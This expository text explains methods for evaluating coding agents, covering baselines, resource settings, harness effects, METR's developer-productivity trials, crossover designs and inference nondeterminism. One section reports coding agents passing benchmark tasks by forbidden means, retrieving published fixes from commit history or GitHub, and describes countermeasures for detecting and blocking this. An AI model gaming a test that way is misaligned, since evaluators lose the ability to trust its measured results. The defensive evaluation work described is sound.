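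The last baseline omits the new part and spends the same money on retries. Conn cites Kapoor and colleagues, who showed that repeated attempts can distort comparisons between agent designs. If planning adds a fifth to the cost of each task, then over 500 tasks it costs as much as 100 extra attempts. The control could use those on 100 tasks where its first attempt produced no usable patch. If 15 of the second attempts succeed, the control reaches 270 solved tasks and the advantage of planning disappears. The control must choose what to retry using only information that a real user would have, such as a missing patch or a newly broken test in the project, and not the results of the benchmark's hidden tests.

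### Machine resources

Agents compile code and run tests, so the machine's memory and processing power affect their scores. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of each for every task. Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on the benchmark with six resource settings, changing nothing else. When the system killed a container (the isolated environment that holds a task) as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, 5.8% of tasks failed through infrastructure errors. With no cap, only 0.5% did, and the pass rate was 6 percentage points higher, twice the gain from the planning step.

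Raising the resource allowance to about three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. The score hardly changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Beyond that point, the agent began to solve tasks it could not solve before. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of Python libraries and run out of memory under a tight limit before writing any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Giving every arm the same allowance is therefore fair in one sense but still favours one style of work, and a planning step could change an agent's style. The paper should state the allowance along with the score.

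The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten attempts each. That is still half the difference the planning team is trying to detect.

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which the system kills the container. The gap should be chosen so that scores at the two levels agree within noise. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the entries ran on matched, documented setups. The planning team's lead is exactly 3 points, so the team should run both arms on identical machines and publish the specification.

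### Model and harness as one system

People often write that a model scored 60% when the score belongs to the model in a particular harness. Liu and colleagues, who found the tie at the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, also grouped its entries by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine harnesses and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points.

Different teams submitted those entries at different times and with different amounts of effort, so they were not an experiment. Three entries that paired the same model with the same named harness scored 198, 277 and 314, so the harness had probably changed between submissions. The 29.8 points measure how far apart entries for one model can be, and a team that swapped harnesses under controlled conditions might see a much smaller difference.

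Lewis ran a controlled comparison of two setups using the open-weight model Qwen3.6. The control gave the model its full history and stopped when the history filled the context window. The treatment shortened older tool results as the window filled, intervened when the model repeated a failing command, and guarded against a few predictable command errors. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the model solved 43 of 169 tasks under the control and 72 under the treatment. Three other models also improved under the same rules.

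The window was very small. Liu and Han count 16,600 tokens in Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions alone. When Lewis widened the window to 262,144 tokens, the control solved 102 tasks and the treatment 101. In the small window, the treatment also used about twice as many model calls and tokens, because it kept working after the control had stopped. Lewis ran each arm only once. The experiment shows that a harness can matter a great deal when the context window is small, but there was no sign that the harness improved the pass rate on these tasks when the window was large.

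Liu and Han tested whether changing the harness altered more outcomes than rerunning the same harness. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a harness swap changed the verdict on 13% of tasks at the median, and so did a plain rerun. Changing the model altered 26%. The largest exceptions involved OpenCode, which trailed Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. Liu and Han traced much of the deficit with the Qwen model to responses that hit a length cap. Claude Code prompted the model to continue after it hit the cap, but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended at the cap, 33 failed.

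Other controlled comparisons also found modest differences in accuracy. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses on 50 tasks. With the same model, accuracy differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, while the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. According to *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), *HarnessTax* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the harness matters little for the accuracy of the most capable models, but the harness can still change the cost by two to three times.

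However, *How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, concludes that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites Claw-SWE-Bench, an experiment with a fixed prompt, budget and workspace, in which scores varied by 27.4 points across harnesses and 29.4 across models. But the scores of 19.1% and 73.4% for one harness with two adapters also come from Claw-SWE-Bench, so part of the 27.4-point range may come from how well each harness was connected.

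The findings are easier to reconcile if harness effects are large when the model is weak, the context window is small or the connection to the benchmark is poor, and usually only a few points otherwise. A difference of a few points may still matter, and small studies can't rule it out. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects even a 13-point difference only about half the time.

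Even small effects can change a ranking, because they differ from model to model. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the order of models within a benchmark. The planning team can therefore claim only that planning raised the pass rate of this model in this harness. It should also publish a rerun of the unchanged control, so that readers can see how much the pass rate differs between identical runs.

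### The dispute over a standard harness

Researchers comparing models rather than harnesses have to decide whether to run every model in the same harness. DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, runs them all in mini-SWE-agent. If each model runs in its vendor's own harness, a difference in scores combines the effects of model and harness, and a buyer who wants to put the model inside another product learns little from it. An open-source standard harness also lets other researchers inspect and repeat the setup. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticize coding benchmarks for merging model, harness and environment into one score, which does not show developers what to improve.

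Opponents reply that nobody uses a model in a minimal harness. Developers buy Claude Code or Codex, and vendors may train a model on the tools and prompts of their own product. Liu and Han cite work in which models trained on the records of one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less. A minimal harness also has weaknesses. mini-SWE-agent can't shorten a long history, so one Qwen model overflowed its context window on 11 of 45 tasks, compared with at most one in each of the other two harnesses. The model also failed most of those 11 tasks in the other harnesses, so the overflows mattered less than they appear to.

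So far, models seem to gain little from running in their own vendor's harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 hard tasks in three runs of Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set it did about 2 points better in Claude Code, a lead that chance could explain. In DeepSeek's own harness, its model scored in the middle of the range set by the other three harnesses. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an analysis called ALE-Claw, in which scores varied more between models than between harnesses and a lean harness kept its accuracy at lower cost. However, Conn cites differences between harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.1 of 5.1 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.8 for Claude Opus 4.7, enough to reorder closely ranked models.

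A study can meet both objections by running every model in a standard harness and in its vendor's own. With four models and 500 tasks, this takes 4,000 attempts per round instead of 2,000. A laboratory that can run only one harness should use the vendor's to advise people buying a finished product, and the standard one to compare models that other developers will build on. In either case, the results should name the harness beside the model, because even a harness described as neutral may suit some models better than others.

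### Runs that break the rules

A model can pass a task by forbidden means, such as copying the fix from the project's commit history, as some did on SWE-Bench Pro, or downloading the published fix. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, used an AI agent to read the records of runs on the same benchmark. It judged that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. Cursor then sealed the project history and restricted internet access. The score of Opus 4.8 Max fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Composer 2.5 lost more, and Cursor had no commercial reason to exaggerate its own model's loss.

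Opus's lead over Composer grew from 12.4 points to 19.0, so a team can't assume that rule-breaking affects both arms equally just because both had the same opportunity. Some of the fall in scores may also reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation.

Blocking an agent's access to the solution works better than instructing it not to look. Liu and Han found that, in their early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. They discarded those runs and blocked the connection at the network level. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks, the agent's account has no administrator rights and can't open the folder that holds the reference solution and the hidden grader. The agent can't access later commits either.

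Some runs will still break the rules, so the team needs a written list of forbidden actions and a way to detect them. Searching the logs for requests to the project's website or for commands that read later commits treats both arms alike, whereas a person or model reading the full record will see the plan and know which arm it came from, which could bias their judgment. The check should cover both failed and successful attempts, because the rules apply to both and the team may otherwise check the results it dislikes more closely.

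The team must also decide in advance how to score a run that breaks the rules. Suppose it finds that 10 of the planning version's 270 successes and 4 of the control's 255 used the published fix. If it leaves the scores alone, planning leads by 3.0 points. If it counts the 14 runs as failures, the lead is 260 to 251, or 1.8 points. If it excludes them from the totals, the scores are 53.1% and 50.6%, a lead of 2.5 points. The team had set 3 points as the smallest gain worth having, so planning passes only if the scores are left alone. All three methods are defensible, so someone who has already seen the scores could justify whichever one gives the result they prefer.

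Counting such runs as failures can badly underestimate a model. Cursor estimated that retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the 87.1 points that Opus 4.8 Max scored. Counting all of those as failures would have cut its score to about 32%, but it scored 73% after Cursor closed the loopholes, so it could evidently solve most of those tasks without retrieving the fix. It is better to close the loophole and rerun every task in both arms, because rerunning only the affected tasks would give one arm more new attempts than the other.

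## Experiments with human developers

A planning step that raises an agent's pass rate may still slow developers down, because they have to read the plan as well as the code change. To find out, researchers need an experiment with people. These experiments measure uplift, which is how much more people get done, or how much faster they work, with AI than without it.

Developers can refuse to take part, secretly use a forbidden tool, or lose interest when they are assigned to a condition they didn't want. Much of the skill in running these experiments is in limiting how much these behaviors distort the results.

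### Randomising tasks, developers or teams

If researchers randomize each task with equal probability, every developer does some tasks with AI and some without. Differences in skill then largely cancel, because a fast developer is fast in both arms, and a few people can supply hundreds of observations. However, each developer has to work without the tool on about half of their tasks, and what they learn on a task with AI carries over to later tasks without it.

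Randomising each developer to one condition removes the switching between conditions, but the study needs many more people because differences in skill no longer cancel out. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomised 54 computer science students this way. Each student built the same small browser game with either a coding agent or a restricted chatbot that offered only generic snippets, so that its users had to write the program themselves. The researchers chose the chatbot over a group with no AI because participants in such groups often break the rule and open ChatGPT. Their result therefore compares an agent with weak AI help. They also gave the students a web programming quiz beforehand so that they could adjust for skill.

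Randomising individuals works badly when developers review one another's code. Suppose five of the ten developers in a team get an agent that saves each of them five hours a week but adds two hours of review per user. If the whole team shares that reviewing equally, everyone does one extra hour. The agent's users gain four hours, the others lose one, and the measured difference is five. If all ten used the agent, each would gain only three hours, because there would be no control group to do half of the extra reviewing.

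Randomising whole teams keeps a tool's benefits and drawbacks within the same unit, but a company with 12 teams then has only 12 units to compare, however many people work in them. Studies across companies usually don't randomise. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. They compared changes in firms that had just adopted the tools with changes over the same months in firms that had not. This method, called staggered difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. That assumption fails if a firm reorganises its engineers in the same month as it buys an assistant.

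### Crossover designs

A crossover is a within-subject design in which the researchers also assign the order of the conditions. In the simplest version, half the participants do one task with AI and then another without it, and the other half do the reverse. Suppose each task takes 60 minutes without AI, AI saves 10 minutes, and practice with the codebase saves 6 minutes on the second task.

| Group | First task | Second task | Apparent saving from AI |
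|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 50 minutes, with AI | 54 minutes, without | 4 minutes |
| AI second | 60 minutes, without | 44 minutes, with AI | 16 minutes |

The two savings average 10 minutes, which is the correct figure. If everyone had worked without AI first, the researchers would have reported a saving of 16 minutes and attributed the effect of practice to the assistant. Fatigue would instead have made the saving look too small.

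Carry-over, where the first condition changes how people perform in the second, is harder to remove. Suppose that people who start with AI never study the code closely and so gain no practice. Their second task then takes 60 minutes instead of 54. The two savings become 10 and 16 minutes, and the average rises to 13, although AI still saves only 10 minutes on any task. This is plausible, since Balepur and colleagues found that students who had used the agent understood their own code much less well than students who had used the chatbot.

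Medical researchers leave a gap between treatments, called a washout period, until the drug has left the body. As Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, point out, the equivalent in software engineering would require participants to unlearn a technique. They follow earlier guidelines by Vegas and colleagues, which recommend dealing with the problem in the analysis through a linear mixed model. In outline, the model is

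*time* = baseline + AI + period + sequence + carry-over + person + noise

Each term estimates one influence on the time, and the "person" term accounts for each participant's usual speed. The simplest crossover produces only four group averages, too few to separate carry-over from an ordinary difference between the two groups. Researchers who expect strong carry-over therefore need more periods, more orders, or a design that gives each person only one condition.

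Few studies follow this advice. Frattini and colleagues examined 67 crossover experiments in 48 papers that cited the guidelines. The experimenters dealt properly with 29.5% of the threats to validity and ignored 47%. Only about 3% of the experiments included carry-over in the model. Papers that don't cite the guidelines probably do worse. The median experiment had 21 participants, mostly students.

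### Tasks and clocks

When everyone does the same task, researchers can score the results the same way and participants can't pick work that suits the tool, but the task may bear little relation to real work. In the best-known early trial, published by Peng and colleagues at GitHub in 2023, 95 freelance programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, object that such a task is unlike most software work and resembles much of the models' training data. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, reports that this trial nevertheless produced the most repeated productivity figure in the literature.

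Developers' own tasks are realistic, but the developers choose which ones to hand over. The output of different tasks is also hard to compare, so many field studies count lines of code, commits (saved changes) or pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they join the project). AI can raise all of these counts without anyone getting more done, for instance if developers split one change into three pull requests. Becker and colleagues avoid this by having developers define each task before the coin toss and then timing how long it takes.

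A study also needs to define when timing starts and stops. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a laboratory study of ten experienced developers, timing ran from when a participant had read the instructions and said "ready" until all the required tests passed. Participants who ran out of time have no completion time under this rule, so the experimenters also counted the tests passed within the limit. Dropping the unfinished tasks would bias the comparison in favor of whichever arm had more of them.

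Developers can log fairly accurately how long a bug took to fix, but they can only guess how long the same bug would have taken without AI. Most problems with self-reported times come from questions of this second kind.

### Why blinding is rarely possible

Developers know whether they have an assistant even when the finished code is marked blind, and their expectations can affect how hard they work and how they remember the day. Researchers can at least hide the scoring guide from participants, as Balepur and colleagues did. Blinding participants is easier when the experiment compares two versions of an assistant. A team testing the planning agent on people could keep the plan off the screen and not tell participants which version they had, though participants would soon work it out if one version paused for a minute before its first edit.

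### METR's early-2025 trial

From February to June 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial that Becker and colleagues describe. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour to do their ordinary work. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were mature, averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting changes.

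Each developer listed real issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, and broke up any that would take longer than about two hours. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed on it. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise, they could use no generative AI. They recorded their screens, submitted their changes for review as usual, and logged their hours, including time spent on the reviewer's corrections.

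The outcome was the percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time without) − 1

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI tasks were slightly harder, judging by the forecasts, so Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression. Other ways of estimating the effect also gave a slowdown.

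A task that would have taken the developers an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%, which would have brought the same task down to about 48 minutes. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning researchers 38%. The developers' forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell long tasks from short ones but misjudged the effect of AI.

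Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might explain the result and found evidence that five contributed: over-optimism about AI, the developers' deep familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, the unreliability of the tools, and undocumented knowledge about the code. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn that the study was too small to establish any single factor as a cause. The reasons developers gave in interviews are open to the same doubt as their estimates of time.

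Compliance was good for a study of this kind. The researchers found three cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings of tasks where AI was prohibited. The 19% is the effect of allowing AI, because developers chose not to use it in 16.4% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. If those tasks took their normal time, the effect of using AI would be nearer 23%. A team deciding whether to buy an assistant cares more about the effect of allowing it, because its developers will also sometimes choose not to use it.

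It is unclear how far the result extends beyond these 16 developers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, assumes that true effects vary between settings as much as they do in medical and economic trials. If so, similar trials could produce anything from a 55% cut in time to a 193% increase, and the chance that AI slows the average population down is between 66% and 79%. The trial is good evidence that these developers were slower with the tools of early 2025, and stronger evidence that they couldn't tell. It provides little evidence about newcomers to a codebase, small new projects or later agents, and Becker and colleagues expressly allowed that AI might speed up work in all three cases.

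### The follow-up of August 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with the same basic design. Ten of the original developers returned, 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, and the two groups supplied more than 800 tasks. METR paid $50 an hour this time. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., February 2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so AI may not have saved time in either group.

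Those intervals reflect chance and nothing else. METR judged the signal unreliable mainly because of who and what had gone missing from the data:

- More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR thinks that the people with the highest expectations of AI stayed away, and that the lower pay made this worse.
- Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting any issue that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it.
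- Some developers were less likely to finish a task when the coin came up "no AI". One finished none of them.
- Developers who set an agent to work and turned to another job while waiting could not say how long the first task had taken.

If developers withhold the tasks on which AI helps most, a study underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose there are 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and that AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40. With AI, the first group takes 54 hours and the second takes 16, so the true saving is 30%. If developers withhold half of the second group, the study includes only 80 tasks, which take 62 hours with AI (54 plus 8), a saving of 22.5%. Random assignment doesn't remove this bias, because developers withhold the tasks before assignment, and a larger sample would only estimate the 22.5% more precisely.

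A team can put bounds on the resulting error by asking developers to log the work they withhold. In the example, if researchers knew that 20 hours of work were missing, they could calculate that the true saving lies between 18% and 38%, assuming AI saves between none and all of that time.

A reanalysis of the METR data fits this account. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a time saving of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the withheld tasks were more extreme cases of the same kind, the savings on them would have been larger. METR believes that the measured speed-up is probably a lower bound and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but it regards its data as only very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

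Only the ten developers who chose to return for the second METR trial can be compared directly across the two trials. The change, often described as a reversal, was from 19% slower with AI tools to 18% faster. Better tools probably explain some of this change, but we can't tell from the trial how much.

### Six alternatives

METR listed six other ways of measuring the effect, each with its own weakness:

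| Approach | What it helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps at higher pay | People are more willing to follow the rules | More money, and little view of long projects |
| Observational data, such as commit records | Nobody has to give up AI | People choose when to use AI, so users and non-users differ |
| Questionnaires | Cheap, and easy to run inside a company | Respondents misjudge how long work would have taken without AI |
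| Fixed tasks | Nobody can withhold a task | Less realism, and a person can do each task only once |
| Tests of agents working alone | Anyone can rerun them | They leave out the developer |
| Randomising by developer | Nobody selects tasks by condition | More people refuse, and the study has less statistical power |

*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a proposal on LessWrong, estimates that fixed tasks would cost roughly $10,000 for each new model, assuming a study needs 50 tasks that each take an engineer with AI about an hour. It estimates perhaps ten times as much for experts in a valuable field.

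METR has since tried this approach but gave every participant AI, which removes the main reason for refusing. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, gave participants eight hours of active work to speed up a script that trains a model. It randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable group reached the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design can show how much a newer model helps compared with an older one, but not how much AI helps a developer who would otherwise work unaided, and a single task can't represent research in general. As unaided controls become harder to recruit, more studies may have to settle for this narrower question.

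### Asking people instead of timing them

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. In *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

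An engineer can truthfully report different gains from AI for the same day's work. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests, at one hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day. The old day's work took eight hours and would now take six, a gain of 33%. The new day's work takes eight hours and would once have taken twelve, a gain of 50%. If the value of a day is the square root of documents times pull requests, it has risen by 41%. A survey that asks "how long would this have taken you without AI?" gets the largest figure, 50%. This overestimate grows when people take on jobs they would not have done before.

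METR also doubts the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and the smallest gains were reported by METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between what developers believed and what was measured. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

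Company evaluations often rest on weaker surveys. In *Empirical Insights from AI-Powered Software Engineering in Practice* (2026), 89.4% of developers said that Claude Code contributed significantly or moderately to their efficiency. The company sent six surveys to 500 people over five months and received 405 responses, about 13.5% of the possible 3,000. There was no control group, and people who had stopped using the tool had little reason to answer. The figure describes respondents' satisfaction and would be a poor basis for calculating savings.

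Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed studies of AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it, of which a typical study used five. Studies of perceptions and general tendencies reported mostly positive effects, while objective measures and statistical tests produced considerably more neutral and negative ones. Wittig and colleagues could not sensibly average the results because there were so many different measures.

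### What other trials found

Before agents became common, most controlled studies found that AI tools saved developers time. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which about 100 participants solved algorithmic problems in Python 42.3% faster with an assistant. The largest field experiment, by Cui and colleagues, covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company and found a 26% increase in completed tasks. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) notes that most of the gain went to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their codebase sped up little or not at all. The result for senior developers is closer to that of METR's first trial than the overall averages are.

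The average also hides differences between companies. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that another paper by Cui and colleagues estimated the increase in weekly pull requests at 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. All these figures concern older tools that completed lines or answered questions, as *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes of the economic studies. They don't transfer to agents that do the whole task, which is one reason a trial has to name the exact tools its participants used.

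Balepur and colleagues tested an agent, though with GPT-4.1, an old model by July 2026. Students with the agent built the game faster and more accurately than students with the chatbot, but then did much worse on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When both groups had to extend their programs with only the chatbot to help, the agent group's lead largely vanished. After adjusting for the quality of the first program, Balepur and colleagues also found that the agent group did worse on this task. This adjusted comparison is less reliable because the agent affected that quality, so the comparison is no longer between the groups that random assignment created. The study is also limited because its participants were students earning extra credit, with 50 minutes for the main task. Still, if the experiment had ended at the first submission, it would have found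 only the agent's advantages.

Using field data, Chen and Stratton found that both assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully translate into more software output for companies. With agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Three economists at MIT and Wharton followed 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026, matching people who adopted AI tools with similar people who had not. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported their estimates in *MIT与沃顿研究：AI编码智能体显著提升代码量但发布版本仅增20%* (2026). Developers who adopted agents that work alongside them wrote 741% more lines of code and opened 65% more pull requests, but released only 20% more software versions. Developers chose whether to adopt, so some of each increase may come from the kind of person who adopts early, but that can't easily explain why the three increases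 differ so much for the same people. A researcher who counted only lines of code would have reported that developers' output grew more than eightfold.

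## Run-to-run variance and how many runs are needed

The planning team's result, 270 solved tasks against 255, comes from one run of each version. A rerun of the unchanged control might solve 248 tasks or 263. To interpret the 15-task lead, the team needs to know how much the count varies between identical runs.

### Why identical requests give different answers

The obvious cause of run-to-run variance is random sampling at temperatures above 0. The draws come from a generator that starts from a seed, a number that researchers can often set. The same seed produces the same draws, so a run repeats exactly if the model, the prompt and the arithmetic also stay the same (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

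On a shared server, the arithmetic can vary between runs. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an example in which summing eight numbers in random orders on an ordinary computer produced 102 different totals.

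Horace He attributes rounding differences between runs of a language model mainly to batching. A server handles many users' requests together, and its arithmetic routines split up long sums differently depending on how many requests they are handling. How busy the server is therefore affects the rounding of everybody's results. A common alternative explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. He argues that this is mostly wrong for language models, since repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times gave identical results.

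The differences are tiny, but the model picks the token with the highest score, and a change in the last digit can reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the final answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems changed.

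Expert routing is another cause of variation in some models. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes systems that cap the number of tokens each expert will process in a batch. If other users' tokens have filled an expert, the system may skip it for yours, so your output can depend on their prompts. Without a cap, routing need not add variation. The model in the Feynman experiment was a mixture of experts, and its 1,000 answers became identical once the lab fixed the order of the additions.

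### Making a model repeatable on one's own hardware

A team can control batching only if it runs the model on its own servers. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, doesn't guarantee repeatable results by default, so that it can run faster. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* page, a team that processes a fixed file of prompts can either make scheduling deterministic or turn on batch invariance, a mode in which a request's result doesn't depend on the other requests processed with it. Only batch invariance is available when vLLM runs as a server, which most agents need. Either way, repeatability is guaranteed only on the same hardware with the same version of vLLM.

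vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still describes the mode as a beta feature. It requires fairly recent NVIDIA processors and lists the models that the developers have tested, including several mixture-of-experts models. It is also slower. In the Thinking Machines Lab test, a batch of 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 seconds with repeatable arithmetic. Xin and colleagues measured the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, a similar program, at 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token. Their own method needed only 1.04 to 1.17 times.

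Switching the mode on does not guarantee that it works for a particular model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores that models assign to tokens when the same text is processed alone or in a batch, whole or in pieces, and from scratch or partly from a cache. vLLM's mode produced matching scores in every comparison with a Llama model. With a Gemma model, both vLLM's mode and SGLang's failed some comparisons of every kind. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the chosen token. But an agent resends its growing history at every step and relies heavily on the cache, so the team should test its own model in the way the agent will use it.

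The agent's environment must also be reproducible. Hydari and Iqbal observe that fixing a seed can't keep a web page unchanged or stop a service from timing out. They suggest taking snapshots of files and databases, and recording tool outputs so the harness can replay them.

All this effort produces an agent that others can check and developers can debug, but it does not replace repeated runs. A repeatable run is still only one of many outcomes the agent could have produced. Adding the planning step changes the prompt, so the treatment's path would differ from the control's even if the plan were useless. To estimate an average, the team has to vary the seed from run to run. This is easy to forget in vLLM, where the seed defaults to 0. A team that turns on batch invariance and leaves the seed at its default could get the same run ten times and report a spread of zero.

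### How one token changes an agent's result

If a chatbot writes "New York City" instead of "Queens, New York", its answer has barely changed. But an agent adds the result of each action to its next prompt, so a small difference can grow at every step.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces two attempts at the same task by an agent using the open-weight model Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. The task was to change Django, a Python web framework, so that programmers could loop directly over the pages of a Paginator, the part of Django that splits long lists into pages. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical. The first attempt then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second "Let me check the Django source code". In the first attempt, the agent correctly guessed which file it needed and searched only there, but it inserted the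 new code in the wrong place, broke the file's syntax and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

Such early splits are typical. With one model at temperature 1, the median pair of attempts split at the fifth token, 0.5% of the way through. At temperature 0, the median split came at the 56th token, still near the beginning. When an agent goes on to write thousands of tokens, its attempts have plenty of time to drift apart after either split.

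### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason and colleagues then measured how much this affects a score. They ran three open-weight models in two harnesses, with each model at its developers' recommended temperature and at 0. Each of the 12 configurations ran ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all.

A single run of a configuration could have produced a score anywhere within a range 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points wide, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation of scores across runs was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The table gives each average pass rate with its standard deviation.

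| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

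Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs. The spread was slightly larger in four, though a standard deviation from ten runs is rough enough that chance could explain each increase. Setting the temperature to 0 also lowered the score of DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. A researcher who sets the temperature to 0 for reproducibility may therefore get a worse agent that is no more consistent.

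In the same runs, agents solved some tasks every time and others only some of the time. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) of 52.9%, and a pass^5 (five successes in five attempts) of 15.5%. It therefore solved about 78 of the 500 tasks in all five attempts and another 187 or so in only some of them. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

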